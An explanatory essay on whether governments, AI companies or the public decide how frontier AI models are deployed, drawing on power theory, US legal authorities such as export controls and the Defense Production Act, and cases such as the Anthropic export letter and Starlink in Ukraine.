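# Who decides how advanced AI is used: governments, companies or the public

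## What it means to decide how AI is used

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies build general-purpose models, which are computer systems that learn patterns from huge collections of text, images and code. These models can answer questions, write software, analyse documents or carry out long tasks on a computer. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. A handful of private companies build them, governments regulate and buy them, and a large part of the public uses them, so all three have some claim to a say in what happens to them. The public's side is called civil society, which covers everyone who acts from outside government and company management, including workers, users, campaign groups, journalists, researchers and voters.

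*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), on the global governance of AI, says that private firms make many of the most consequential choices, including what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. It also says that some of the industry's chokepoints, such as computing power and cloud services, show that at least some states continue to have power. A decision made inside a company can still be shaped by the wishes of people outside it. A company that sets a release date in its own boardroom may be doing what a ministry wants, or what it expects its customers to tolerate.

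### How a model reaches its users

A model begins with training, a computation that can run for months on many thousands of specialised chips. Training produces a file of numbers, called the weights, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Management decides to start training, but it needs the cooperation of investors, chip makers, cloud firms, and the public authorities that grant permits for data centres and power lines. Electricity also gives states leverage over AI firms. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, cite a forecast that the world's data centres will need about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, more than twice the earlier level, and point out that a state could cut AI firms off from a public grid or threaten to.

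The developer's own staff are usually the first to use a new model, often to write code or work on the next model. Outsiders have the least say at this stage because they may not know the model exists. Unless a law requires the company to report it, only management and perhaps some employees can object. A limited release then gives access to chosen customers, outside testers or government evaluators. The company decides whom to include, although a government may press it to grant the government access or to remove someone else.

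With general access, anyone who accepts the terms can use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface, which lets other software send it requests. The weights stay on servers that the company owns or rents, so the company can watch for misuse, close accounts, quickly change the model or switch it off. A government can block the service in its territory or set conditions for it, and a cloud host or an app store can refuse to carry it.

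A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over how the model is used. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on private machines, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies. A licence may still forbid certain uses, but the developer will struggle to enforce it because it cannot see how people use the model.

Government contracts are a separate way to decide how AI is used. An agency buys access to a model, sometimes on closed networks where the developer's staff cannot see what users do. Both sides must agree to the contract, and either can pull out, subject to any legal powers the state has to compel the developer. The legislature that approves the agency's budget can also block the purchase. The agency and the developer are likely to disagree over the usage policy, which is the developer's contractual rules on what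 customers may do with its model.

### Five deployment decisions

A decision to deploy an AI system involves several choices, although people often speak of it as one. The choices are whether to release the system at all, to whom, for which uses, on what terms, and when its supplier or a public authority will withdraw it.

Suppose a company builds a model and decides to release it through an interface in its home country. A neighbouring country's regulator blocks the service for a year, until the company files safety documents, so the regulator decides who gets access during that time. A hospital group there then buys access to summarise patients' notes, and a nurses' union wins a promise that managers will not use the model to plan shifts, so the hospital and the union together decide how it is used. The company and the hospital set the terms in a contract. The company insists that a doctor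 check every summary, and the hospital insists that the company delete patients' data within a day. Two years later, the company retires the model to free computing power for a newer one. The hospital would have liked to keep it, and could have if the company had published the weights.

### The counterfactual test of influence

Influence is the difference an actor's wishes make to an outcome, compared with what would have happened without them. This comparison comes from political science, where Robert Dahl held in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that one actor has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do what it otherwise would not. In his example, a policeman who sends drivers down a side street has power over them, but a man on a street corner who "commands" them to keep to the right has none, because they would have done so anyway.

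Dahl then turned the comparison into a subtraction. Let p1 be the probability that B does something if A acts, and p2 the probability that B does it if A does not act. The amount of A's power, in that one respect and by that one means, is

M = p1 − p2

In his example, a student named Jones has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request doesn't change that chance, so M is zero. A threat to fail him raises it to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. M can also be negative, as with a son who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn.

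By Dahl's measure, a government can get what it asks for while having little influence on the outcome. Suppose a minister asks an AI company to delay a release, and the company does. If its engineers had just found a fault and the chance of a delay was already 0.8, a request that raised it to 0.9 added only 0.1. (The numbers are invented.) Once the minister has asked, nobody can observe p2, the chance of a delay without the request. Dahl admitted that his formal definition would be hard to apply, and expected researchers to adopt different working measures for different problems. Evidence of what would have happened otherwise is nearly always indirect, such as a release plan from before the request or the conduct of a similar company that received none.

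Timing can help show who decides. Dahl imagined a corporation whose president gets instant compliance with every policy he announces, until an investigator finds that the head of sales had suggested each policy to him beforehand.

Who decides how AI is used also depends on why others obey. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, describe an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. The man halts, but he is a trained soldier who would have obeyed an unarmed sentry just as promptly, so the gun made no difference. A second man ignores the order and the sentry shoots him. Bachrach and Baratz call this force rather than power, because the sentry did not get the compliance he wanted. By this reasoning, a government that penalises a company has failed to exercise power over it if the company still refuses to comply, though the penalty may make the government's threats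 more credible to others.

Bachrach and Baratz use "influence" only for cases without threats. Dahl uses "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably. His looser usage is more convenient for AI, where it can be hard to tell a request from a threat. On this usage, compulsion is one kind of influence, in which a government forces a company to act by legal order, penalty or threat.

Dahl could get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He also thought no one could say which of them had more power, because no valid method combines the type of response, the number of people and the change in probability into a single scale. The same problem arises in comparing a company that controls when to retire a model with a government that controls which countries may have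 it. An overall ranking of governments, companies and the public would therefore be arbitrary. A comparison within one of the five deployment decisions is more likely to be valid.

### Open conflict, the agenda and structural power

The most obvious way to have influence is to win an open dispute. For *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut. As Baldwin recounts in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Dahl judged the people whose proposals succeeded to be the most influential, and found that they were different people in each area. This became known as the pluralist conclusion. The method suits AI disputes that reach a court or a legislature, where opposing positions are on record and can be compared with the outcome.

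Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that a study of this kind starts too late. Somebody may already have shaped a community's values, myths and procedures so that only "safe" issues are discussed and threatening proposals never come up. They called this nondecision-making. An AI company would be practising it if it got a legislature to debate only how firms should label a product, and never whether they may sell it. So would a government that classified its use of a model to keep parliament from debating it.

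Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, replied that the concept had not become a useful analytic tool, partly because it does not separate covert control by particular people from the general bias of a political system. That complaint seems fair. A lack of debate about some use of AI does not show that anyone suppressed the debate. An investigator needs some evidence, such as a draft bill that its sponsor dropped after a meeting. Baldwin thinks the dispute was about measurement, because Bachrach and Baratz attacked one of six measures in *Who Governs?*, while Dahl's abstract definition already allowed for agenda control.

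Structural power is influence that a company has without lobbying, because governments depend on its investment, services or knowledge. The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the best-known account of it in *Politics and Markets* (1977). *Bringing Power Back In* (Paster, 2015) explains the reasoning. A government's tax revenue and re-election chances depend on the economy, the economy depends on what firms invest, and firms will invest less or go elsewhere if policy becomes hostile to them. Officials know this, so they avoid hostile measures without being asked and even seek advice from business. Lindblom wrote of an "unspoken deference" to the needs of business.

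Governments can depend on AI companies for knowledge as well as investment. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that states rely on private experts for military AI because most of the innovation happens in the private sector. As an example of economic dependence, Singh and Reuel cite Singapore, where the technology industry contributed 17.7% of GDP in 2024. That figure covers far more than AI developers, and while it shows that Singapore has something to lose, it doesn't show that its government has yielded to the industry.

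According to Marsh, Akram and Birkett (2016), in *The Structural Power of Business*, Lindblom still thought the system largely pluralist rather than ruled by business, because governments hold things that business needs, notably legitimacy and control over policy. The later evidence is mixed. Paster reports a test on American corporate taxes in which tax cuts were associated with business money in elections but not with falling investment. In another test, on 16 affluent democracies, low investment did lead to tax cuts, though the effect was small, and stronger in economic crises. *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* (2015) acknowledges that business also loses often, and that earlier scholarship struggled to reconcile this with the state's supposed dependence on business. Culpepper (2016), in *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, answers that structural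 power is neither automatic nor one-sided, and that the American state and the largest banks in its market depend on each other.

Policymakers also have to recognise that they depend on a developer before that dependence gives it power over them. *Structural power in comparative political economy* (Fairfield, 2015) ties structural power to what policymakers perceive and expect. A minister who wrongly believes that a developer is about to move abroad may still yield to it.

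Counting who wins disputes captures little besides open conflict. Agenda control keeps disputes from arising, and with structural power officials give way before anyone asks them to. The count can even lead to the wrong conclusion about who has power. Bachrach and Baratz cite what the political scientist Carl Friedrich called the rule of anticipated reactions. A president who sends Congress only bills it will like can see every one become law and still have no power over Congress. Similarly, a regulator that proposes only what the leading AI companies have already accepted will appear just as successful. Conversely, if a company shelves a product because it expects a ban, the government has influenced the company without a dispute that could be counted.

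Dahl later adjusted his definition with this in mind. Baldwin notes that from 1976 Dahl looked at whether an actor's preferences lead to a change in someone else's behaviour, which makes it easier to account for anticipated reactions. Under this definition, a government can influence a company before taking any action.

Structural power is hard to prove. Paster observes that a power which requires no action and never varies gives researchers nothing to investigate, and Marsh and colleagues leave open how to establish a power that nobody can directly observe. Bachrach and Baratz were more confident, pointing out that courts infer intent from conduct and that a researcher with enough detail can do the same. For AI, the evidence might be internal records in which officials explain why they held back, or a comparison between governments that depend on a developer to different degrees. Without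 such evidence, a claim of structural power is a guess, though it may be a good one.

### The levers each side holds

Governments can pass laws, require approval before a release, subsidise developers, and buy from them or stop buying. They can also impose export controls, which require government permission before a technology goes abroad or to foreign nationals. The US government can exclude a supplier by designating it a supply-chain risk, a finding that its products endanger government systems. Some statutes also let governments order a company to act.

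Companies can hold a model back, choose their customers, write and enforce usage policies, refuse a contract, keep technical details secret, lobby, and move abroad or threaten to.

Members of civil society can vote, sue, strike, resign, leak information, boycott products, publish research, and draw public attention to issues that officials and executives would rather avoid.

Singh and Reuel divide the levers of states and companies into political, economic and technical ones. They stress that each side often uses its levers to strengthen the other. For example, a state may give a developer subsidies and priority access to chips, while the developer may supply surveillance tools and economic growth. Their list covers more than influence in the counterfactual sense, because it includes effects that no one may have wanted, such as automation that disrupts a government's employment plans. They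 also concede that it is unclear whether companies undermine state power on purpose. In their list, the public is mainly an audience for states and companies to educate, persuade or keep uninformed.

Johansen and Kruck argue that tight state control of private experts erodes the independent expertise that made them worth hiring, while loose control lets them develop or sell things the state does not want. They distinguish four ways for a state to exert control: binding rules with sanctions (set in a contract or a law), voluntary codes, building up its own capacity until it can do without the experts, and pooling capacity with them. They trace American policy on autonomous weapons through all four and find that it never settled on one.

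The evidence on how civil society can exert influence comes from outside AI. Fairfield, whose main case is a Chilean tax reform of 2014, argues that elections can counteract the power of business and that popular mobilisation does so more effectively. Voters know they have a stake in taxes, but few outsiders would even hear of a model that a developer uses only in-house, and fewer still would protest about it.

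## The view that governments decide when they choose to

Companies and citizens get most of their power over how AI is used from the law. A developer can turn a customer away because contract law lets it, and voters can remove a minister because the constitution provides for elections. People who think that governments decide how AI is used therefore argue that companies can release models only as long as the state allows it, and that a government that leaves developers alone has chosen to do so.

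### Force, territory and legitimacy

If a company defies a court order to shut down a data centre, the police can shut it down by force, and no company may lawfully use force in return. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), welcomes this inequality in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He says that because governments have the biggest guns, people settle their disputes in courts and other institutions instead of fighting.

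Developers need more from governments than electricity and building permits. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* also lists chips, public contracts and access to foreign markets. Many of the developers' researchers come from abroad and need visas. A government could pressure a developer by withholding any of these, without passing a law about AI.

The claim that only elected governments may decide on war and security is about who ought to decide rather than who does. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* sets out the Pentagon's case. On this view, whether something counts as a weapon, or whether a human is meaningfully "in the loop", is a legal and political judgement that democracies leave to legislatures, courts and military authorities. If every supplier had its own rules, an operation might comply with one company's policy and break another's. A supplier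 that can suspend its service in a crisis also has something close to a veto over the state. The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* adds that a democratic state answers to its people, while a company answers first to its investors and customers.

A company's refusal to supply AI is much weaker than a veto, though, if the government can buy from someone else or build its own system. The appeal to democracy is also weaker where the legislature hasn't acted. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) blames Congress for setting no substantive rules on military AI, which left the Pentagon and a vendor to fight over what the rules should be.

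### What US law lets the government order

American officials can compel a company only where the law lets them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (2024) surveyed the laws officials might use and concluded that a full licensing system for frontier models would need new legislation, though existing statutes could supply parts of one.

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, is on paper the most forceful of these tools. In its mildest use, the president can make a company fill a government order before any other, so an AI developer would have to serve the government's requests first. Agencies use this power regularly, including when they buy software. The president can also make any capable company accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence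 requires. Presidents have rarely tested these broader powers. Another part of the act lets officials demand information. President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on it to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests, and President Trump rescinded the order in 2025.

Suppose the Pentagon uses the act to order a model without the developer's usage policy. Officials would say this is the same product on different terms, since the weights have not changed. The developer would answer that it does not sell an unrestricted version, and the act's regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. Rozenshtein thinks both sides have a serious case but that the breadth of the allocation power favours the government. He is more doubtful that the government could order the developer to retrain the model without its safeguards. A retrained model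 looks much more like a new product, and forcing a company to express values it rejects might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Defying an order can bring criminal penalties, so a developer would probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order.

The act is better suited to helping the government obtain a model than to helping it stop one. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) finds no clear basis in the act for making developers submit their models to government vetting. The Institute for Law & AI imagined that officials might delay a dangerous model by telling an unlicensed developer to give other work priority, but called this unprecedentedly aggressive. The act also lapses unless Congress keeps extending it, and the extension in force in early 2026 ran only until September of that year.

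Emergency powers are also broad, but they mostly cover dealings with other countries. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares a national emergency can investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or a foreign national. The emergency must come at least in substantial part from abroad. A president might use the act to stop a developer selling subscriptions overseas until its model passes a safety test, but not to control what the developer sells to Americans. The act also exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether model weights would count. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the act does not authorise tariffs, as Hickey (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*. A president who stretched the act to cover AI might therefore struggle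 to defend that in court. An older law, section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, lets a president close or seize certain electronic devices in an emergency, arguably including the computers in a data centre. No president has used it, and Ball and Frazier doubt that courts would accept either law as a basis for vetting American models.

Export controls have reached further in practice. The Commerce Department keeps the list of controlled items, and showing one to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. The department can also skip the usual rule-making and send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once. In June 2026 it sent one to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, about the company's two newest models. The rule applied to foreigners, but Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, including Americans,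 because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

The legal basis for that letter is uncertain. Weights are the easiest part of a model to control, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), but people who use a model online never receive the weights. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. The letter cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using such grounds against every foreign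 national. Export controls also generally exempt software that anyone may freely obtain and pass on, so they do little to restrict weights that a developer has already published.

The government can order an inventor to keep an invention secret, but few AI developers need to worry about such orders. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defence agency that thinks an invention would endanger national security notifies the patent office. The office then withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention, as Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* explains. Agencies can renew the order every year, and an inventor who breaks it risks a fine or prison. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) counted 5,792 orders in effect that year, the most since 1993. Most cover work that the government itself sponsored, and only 43 of that year's new orders applied to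 private inventors. The procedure begins with a patent application, so it doesn't apply to training methods that a company keeps as trade secrets. A secrecy order also can't force anyone to build a model or hand one over.

The last power is to stop buying. The government can write conditions into its contracts, and courts have been lenient about those conditions. It could require suppliers to let officials test a model before release, for example, but a developer can avoid this by giving up federal money. A supply-chain-risk designation goes further because it also affects the company's other customers. When the Pentagon designated Anthropic in February 2026, defence contractors had to certify that they were not using Claude in their Pentagon work. An analysis in Lawfare argued that the designation went beyond the statute, and by April two federal courts had reached opposing conclusions.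 Even under a valid designation, the company can still sell to everyone else.

None of these powers clearly lets a president forbid an American company to release a model to Americans. They give a president more control over who abroad can have a model and the terms on which the government gets one. As people who hold this view can point out, Congress could fill the gap with a single statute, but until it does, the government's permission is harder to withdraw than they suggest.

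### Forecasts of a government project

Aschenbrenner expected the state to go beyond orders of this kind. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, and the superintelligence he thought would soon follow. He predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. He did not think this had to mean literal nationalisation, because the labs might relate to the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

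Aschenbrenner expects the US government to act late and then suddenly, as it did over Covid in March 2020. The trigger might be an AI system that hacks critical infrastructure, or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the labs. Officials would then conclude that a start-up cannot protect its model weights from a foreign intelligence service, and that no chief executive should control what amounts to a decisive weapon. Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, though he also argues at length that a government project is the only sane option.

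In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) finds that by May 2026 most of Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy had held up or were on track, but his political forecasts had not. The labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and Washington had loosened its controls on chip exports. Dubach calls this verdict provisional because the deadline has not passed. The export letter to Anthropic came three weeks after Dubach's cut-off date and is better evidence for Aschenbrenner than anything Dubach assessed, but it blocked access to the company's models and did not bring their development under state control.

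In the Cairo Review's more gradual forecast, the government first uses reports and tests to see what the labs are doing. It then makes some releases conditional on its approval, and later draws the labs into classified work and gives them priority for hardware and power. It seizes the labs outright only if these steps fail or a crisis hits. A direct takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly, so private ownership under heavy supervision looks more likely. Partial public ownership is another possibility. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reports that in June 2026 Trump spoke favourably of federal stakes in AI companies, while David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned against them.

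Some support for the idea comes from inside the industry. Around the start of March 2026, just after OpenAI had signed a contract with the Pentagon, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) quotes him as "terrified" of AI companies that act as if they had more power than the government. A few days later he told an investors' conference that government is supposed to be the more powerful of the two, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?*

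These remarks were easy for OpenAI to make, since it had a new government customer to please. But OpenAI reserved the right to interpret the Constitution for itself, so it did not fully accept that government decides. Altman called the treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent", and said that OpenAI would not take part in mass surveillance even if it became legal, because such surveillance would violate the Constitution.

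### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponised interdependence* how a state can get power from networks that it neither built nor owns. New members of a network tend to join where there are already many others, so payments and data come to flow through a few hubs. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, and most of the important ones are in rich countries, above all the United States. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

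Governments have used SWIFT, the messaging service for international bank transfers, for both surveillance and sanctions, although neither SWIFT nor the banks set out to create a weapon. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies used its data to trace terrorist funding, and in 2012 the United States and Europe made it cut off Iranian banks, as Lawfare recounts.

A state can use a hub on its territory only if it has the laws and agencies to give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could make internet companies hand over information but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off from the network. If the courts accept that remote access to a model is an export, the Commerce Department will have the power to cut other countries off from one kind of internet service.

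The theory fits AI fairly well. A 2023 essay in Just Security applied it to AI's physical infrastructure, noting that American companies owned most of the world's data and cloud computing centres and that chip factories in Taiwan relied on equipment from the United States. Frontier models are hubs too, because a few companies serve customers all over the world. But the theory applies less well to goods with many interchangeable suppliers, and a customer can switch models more easily than a bank can leave SWIFT.

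### Objections and replies

Governments may know too little to use their powers well. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) observe in *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* that policymaking is slow, that public salaries are too low to compete for scarce talent, and that officials understand AI less well than the leading developers do. Aschenbrenner largely concedes this. He recalls that the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his work on the atomic bomb, and that an American committee ignored a crucial British report for months. He still prefers a clumsy government to start-ups under commercial pressure, and in his scenario the researchers would keep doing the research. Stopping a model also takes less expertise than building one. But officials may need private help even to do that, since the June letter reportedly followed a warning from another American company.

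A second difficulty is that a government cannot easily punish a supplier it needs. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened both to exclude Anthropic as a risk and to compel it to provide its services because they were essential. Rozenshtein remarks that the two threats are hard to reconcile, but adds that a threat does not have to survive in court if it is credible enough to change behaviour. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms by then, but Anthropic still refused.

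Courts are a more serious obstacle, as the tariff ruling showed. But a court is part of the state, and a company that wins a case against a president has persuaded one branch of government to restrain another. This argument works for statutes, which Congress can amend, but not for the First Amendment, which also binds Congress. Delay also tends to help the executive. The tariffs stayed in force during the litigation (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the export letter to Anthropic lasted only 18 days, too short a time for most lawsuits.

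Capital, talent and customers can all leave. Foreign researchers may take their skills elsewhere if a government bars them from the models they work on. Another Lawfare article reports that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Developers who use such a service can switch easily, so the figure probably overstates how fast a hospital or a bank would move. Aschenbrenner answers that the frontier will belong to two or three companies whose computing clusters cost hundreds of billions of dollars, with open models a couple of years behind. A cluster that size cannot be moved abroad quickly, but a model's weights can. Dubach points out that governments could control nuclear weapons because bombs need uranium or plutonium, whereas anyone who steals a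 model can copy it without limit.

The phrase "when they choose to" makes this view hard to disprove, since its defenders can explain any inaction as a choice. By the counterfactual test, much depends on why a government held back. In spring 2026 Trump delayed an order that would have set up a voluntary reporting system for advanced models, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, as Axios recounts in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The version he eventually signed ruled out mandatory licensing. He had the authority to sign the first version, but his stated reason for waiting was that the country needed its AI companies to stay ahead, which is close to what Lindblom meant by structural power.

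## The view that companies decide

People who think that companies decide how AI is used argue that governments usually put off decisions about it, which leaves developers to make them. By the time officials understand a model and agree on what to do about it, the developer has chosen its safeguards, released it and signed up customers who depend on it. Any later law has to take those customers into account.

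### From telephone monopolies to AI developers

The general argument is older than the AI companies. In *The declining authority of states*, the first chapter of her book *The Retreat of the State*, Susan Strange (1996) wrote that heads of government may be the last to notice how much authority they have lost over their own economies. Strange, a scholar of international political economy, traced power to four sources in the book's *Preface*. People have power if they can provide or threaten security, grant or withhold credit, control access to knowledge, or decide what to produce, where and on what terms. Governments have no monopoly on any of the four. Strange's central claim is that on many crucial issues markets "are the masters over the governments of states". *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) quotes this claim and applies it to AI companies.

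Strange's extreme example was telecommunications, which she discussed in the chapter *Telecoms*. States had once claimed the right to censor what people wrote and to control the post, the telegraph and the telephone. In about a decade they lost much of this control to company managers. Strange attributed the change to new technology, market demand and a shift in US policy. Other governments then gave up their exclusive control to keep their economies competitive. The US government therefore played a large part in other governments' loss of control, and Strange thought that authority ended up with both the governments and the firms of rich countries, above all the United States. Her example is better evidence that most states have lost control than that all of them have.

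Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, made a similar argument about digital companies in 2021 and called the emerging order "technopolar". He said in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* that a few very large technology companies had enough power to take control of societies, economies and even national security from states. He thinks AI widened their lead because only a few companies have the data, computing power and talent to build advanced models, and any rules for today's models would be out of date before governments could apply them.

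Bremmer has since moved somewhat away from the view that companies decide. In May 2025, in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he described a "fusion" of government and technology companies in the United States. He argued that advanced AI can't grow without state support, so technology leaders who had once hoped to escape government were now trying to capture it. He added that technology firms in China serve the Communist Party's goals.

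The legal scholar Simon Chesterman makes a narrower claim in *Architecture Without an Architect?*. He accepts that states can still regulate markets and impose costs on companies, but he thinks their authority no longer matches where the important decisions are made, which is inside a few firms. He points to the Global Digital Compact, which United Nations members adopted in 2024. In it, governments committed to keeping their digital laws in line with international law, but they only called on technology companies to respect human rights.

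### How developers get to decide first

Ownership lets developers decide first how advanced AI is used. Private clusters of chips account for most of the world's large-scale AI computing, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*. By 2025 there were 85 public or partly public AI supercomputers in China, 44 in Europe and Central Asia and 41 in North America, but these counts don't show how large the machines are. Public agencies can also rent private machines through commercial cloud services, but the owner stays in charge of them. The Pentagon has asked for $4.2 billion for its own computing power in fiscal year 2027, under a programme that had received no money before, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*.

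Officials also depend on developers to learn what a model can do. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, argues that it is mainly the leading labs that understand the strengths and weaknesses of new models, so a sudden advance could catch governments unprepared. He thinks the firms could also set technical and safety standards that pre-empt government ones. Stanford HAI counted 102 witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI in 2025, of whom 37% came from industry and 15% from universities.

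In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) goes further and argues that this opacity gives companies the authority to define what the technology means. He compared two 2024 essays, one by Sam Altman of OpenAI and one by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Both present very capable AI as more or less inevitable and imply that the writer's company is indispensable to making it go well. Barkett acknowledges that his method can't show whether readers believed the essays' claims. Two essays are weak evidence that the industry has this authority, but they do show that its leaders want a say in more than engineering.

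Developers are also usually faster than governments. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and lawmakers hurried to add rules for models of that kind before they adopted the act in 2024. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. Governments sometimes act much faster, as they did with the export letter to Anthropic in June 2026, but that was an attempt to limit who could use a model that already existed.

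Companies may have their widest influence through defaults. A usage policy forbids the same things to a great many customers, and training a model to refuse some requests affects its users everywhere. If a developer retrained its model to stop estimating safe doses of medicines, users in every country would lose those estimates without any legislature having voted on the change. A health ministry could object, but only if it found out, and many users would never know that the model used to provide estimates.

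In *Authority beyond the state*, Strange argued that one can recognise authority outside the state only by its outcomes, and that anyone who changes the choices open to others exercises it. By that standard, the developer in this example exercises authority. But users who have alternatives can get around a default. A patient can ask another company's model, and a hospital can run an open-weight model and retrain it. If every developer would have made the same change for fear of the same lawsuits, the courts had more influence on the outcome than any one company.

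### Public and private spending on AI

Companies spend far more on AI than governments do, at least in the United States. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds up the capital spending that five companies plan for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta, and up to $88 billion at SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI. The total is not far short of the roughly $1 trillion that the United States is spending on defence this fiscal year, but it isn't a valid sum because the published figures cover different things.

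| Who spends | Period | What the figure covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five US technology companies | 2026, planned | All capital spending, including data centres and chips | Up to $828 billion | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Private investors in the US | 2025 | Private investment in AI | $285.9 billion | Stanford HAI |
| US federal government | 2013–2024 | AI contracts, grants and similar agreements | $20.4 billion | Stanford HAI |
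| US federal government | Fiscal 2025 | AI research and development outside defence | About $3.3 billion | Segal |
| European governments, including the UK | 2013–2024 | AI contracts only, often at their maximum value | About $3.7 billion | Stanford HAI |
| Chinese government guidance funds | 2000–2023 | Investment in AI firms, estimated | $184 billion | Stanford HAI |

The first figure overstates spending on AI because it includes Amazon's spending on warehouses and SpaceX's on rockets. The federal figures come from public records, which leave out classified contracts. Even so, American private investment in AI in 2025 was almost fifty times the roughly $5.9 billion that federal agencies committed in 2024. It was also 23 times China's private investment in 2025, but Stanford HAI cautions that private figures probably understate Chinese spending because the state invests through its own funds.

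Spending measures what an actor could do, but not its influence. The export letter of June 2026 cost the Commerce Department almost nothing, but it led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models. A company can also spend heavily just to keep up with its rivals and end up with more computing power but no more say over who may use AI or for what.

Heavy spending can even make a company more dependent on others, because a developer that has to reassure its lenders every few months is not entirely free to choose when it releases a model or what it charges. In the third quarter of 2026, four of the five companies spent more on capital investments than their operations brought in, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, and some were looking to borrow or raise more money. On 30 October, partly because shareholders were worried about this spending, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1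 trillion in market value in a day.

### Starlink in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers a more recent telecommunications example than any of Strange's. Starlink is a satellite internet service owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. When Russia invaded in February 2022 and attacked Ukraine's communications, SpaceX activated the service there and delivered thousands of terminals within days, free of charge, as Bremmer (2025) recounts in *The Technopolar Paradox*. Ukraine's army came to rely on it. No other supplier could have provided anything similar so quickly, so SpaceX's decision probably made a large difference.

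Later that year, Ukraine asked Musk to extend the service to Crimea so that Ukrainian sea drones could attack Russian naval vessels. Musk refused. According to Bremmer, he feared escalation, and even the Pentagon couldn't change his mind. Bremmer concludes that an unelected billionaire had altered the course of a war.

Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast during the attack. Isaacson corrected this in September 2023, after Musk objected that the area had never had coverage and that he had only declined to turn it on. Musk also said that American sanctions barred SpaceX from serving Crimea without the government's approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from the president. If he is right about the sanctions, the service might have stayed off regardless of what he wanted, and his refusal mattered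 less than Bremmer suggests.

Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a shutdown of Starlink in the Kherson region in late September 2022, and that this cut off Ukrainian troops during a counter-offensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, but it has acknowledged another restriction. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink for controlling drones, because it had never intended the service as a weapon.

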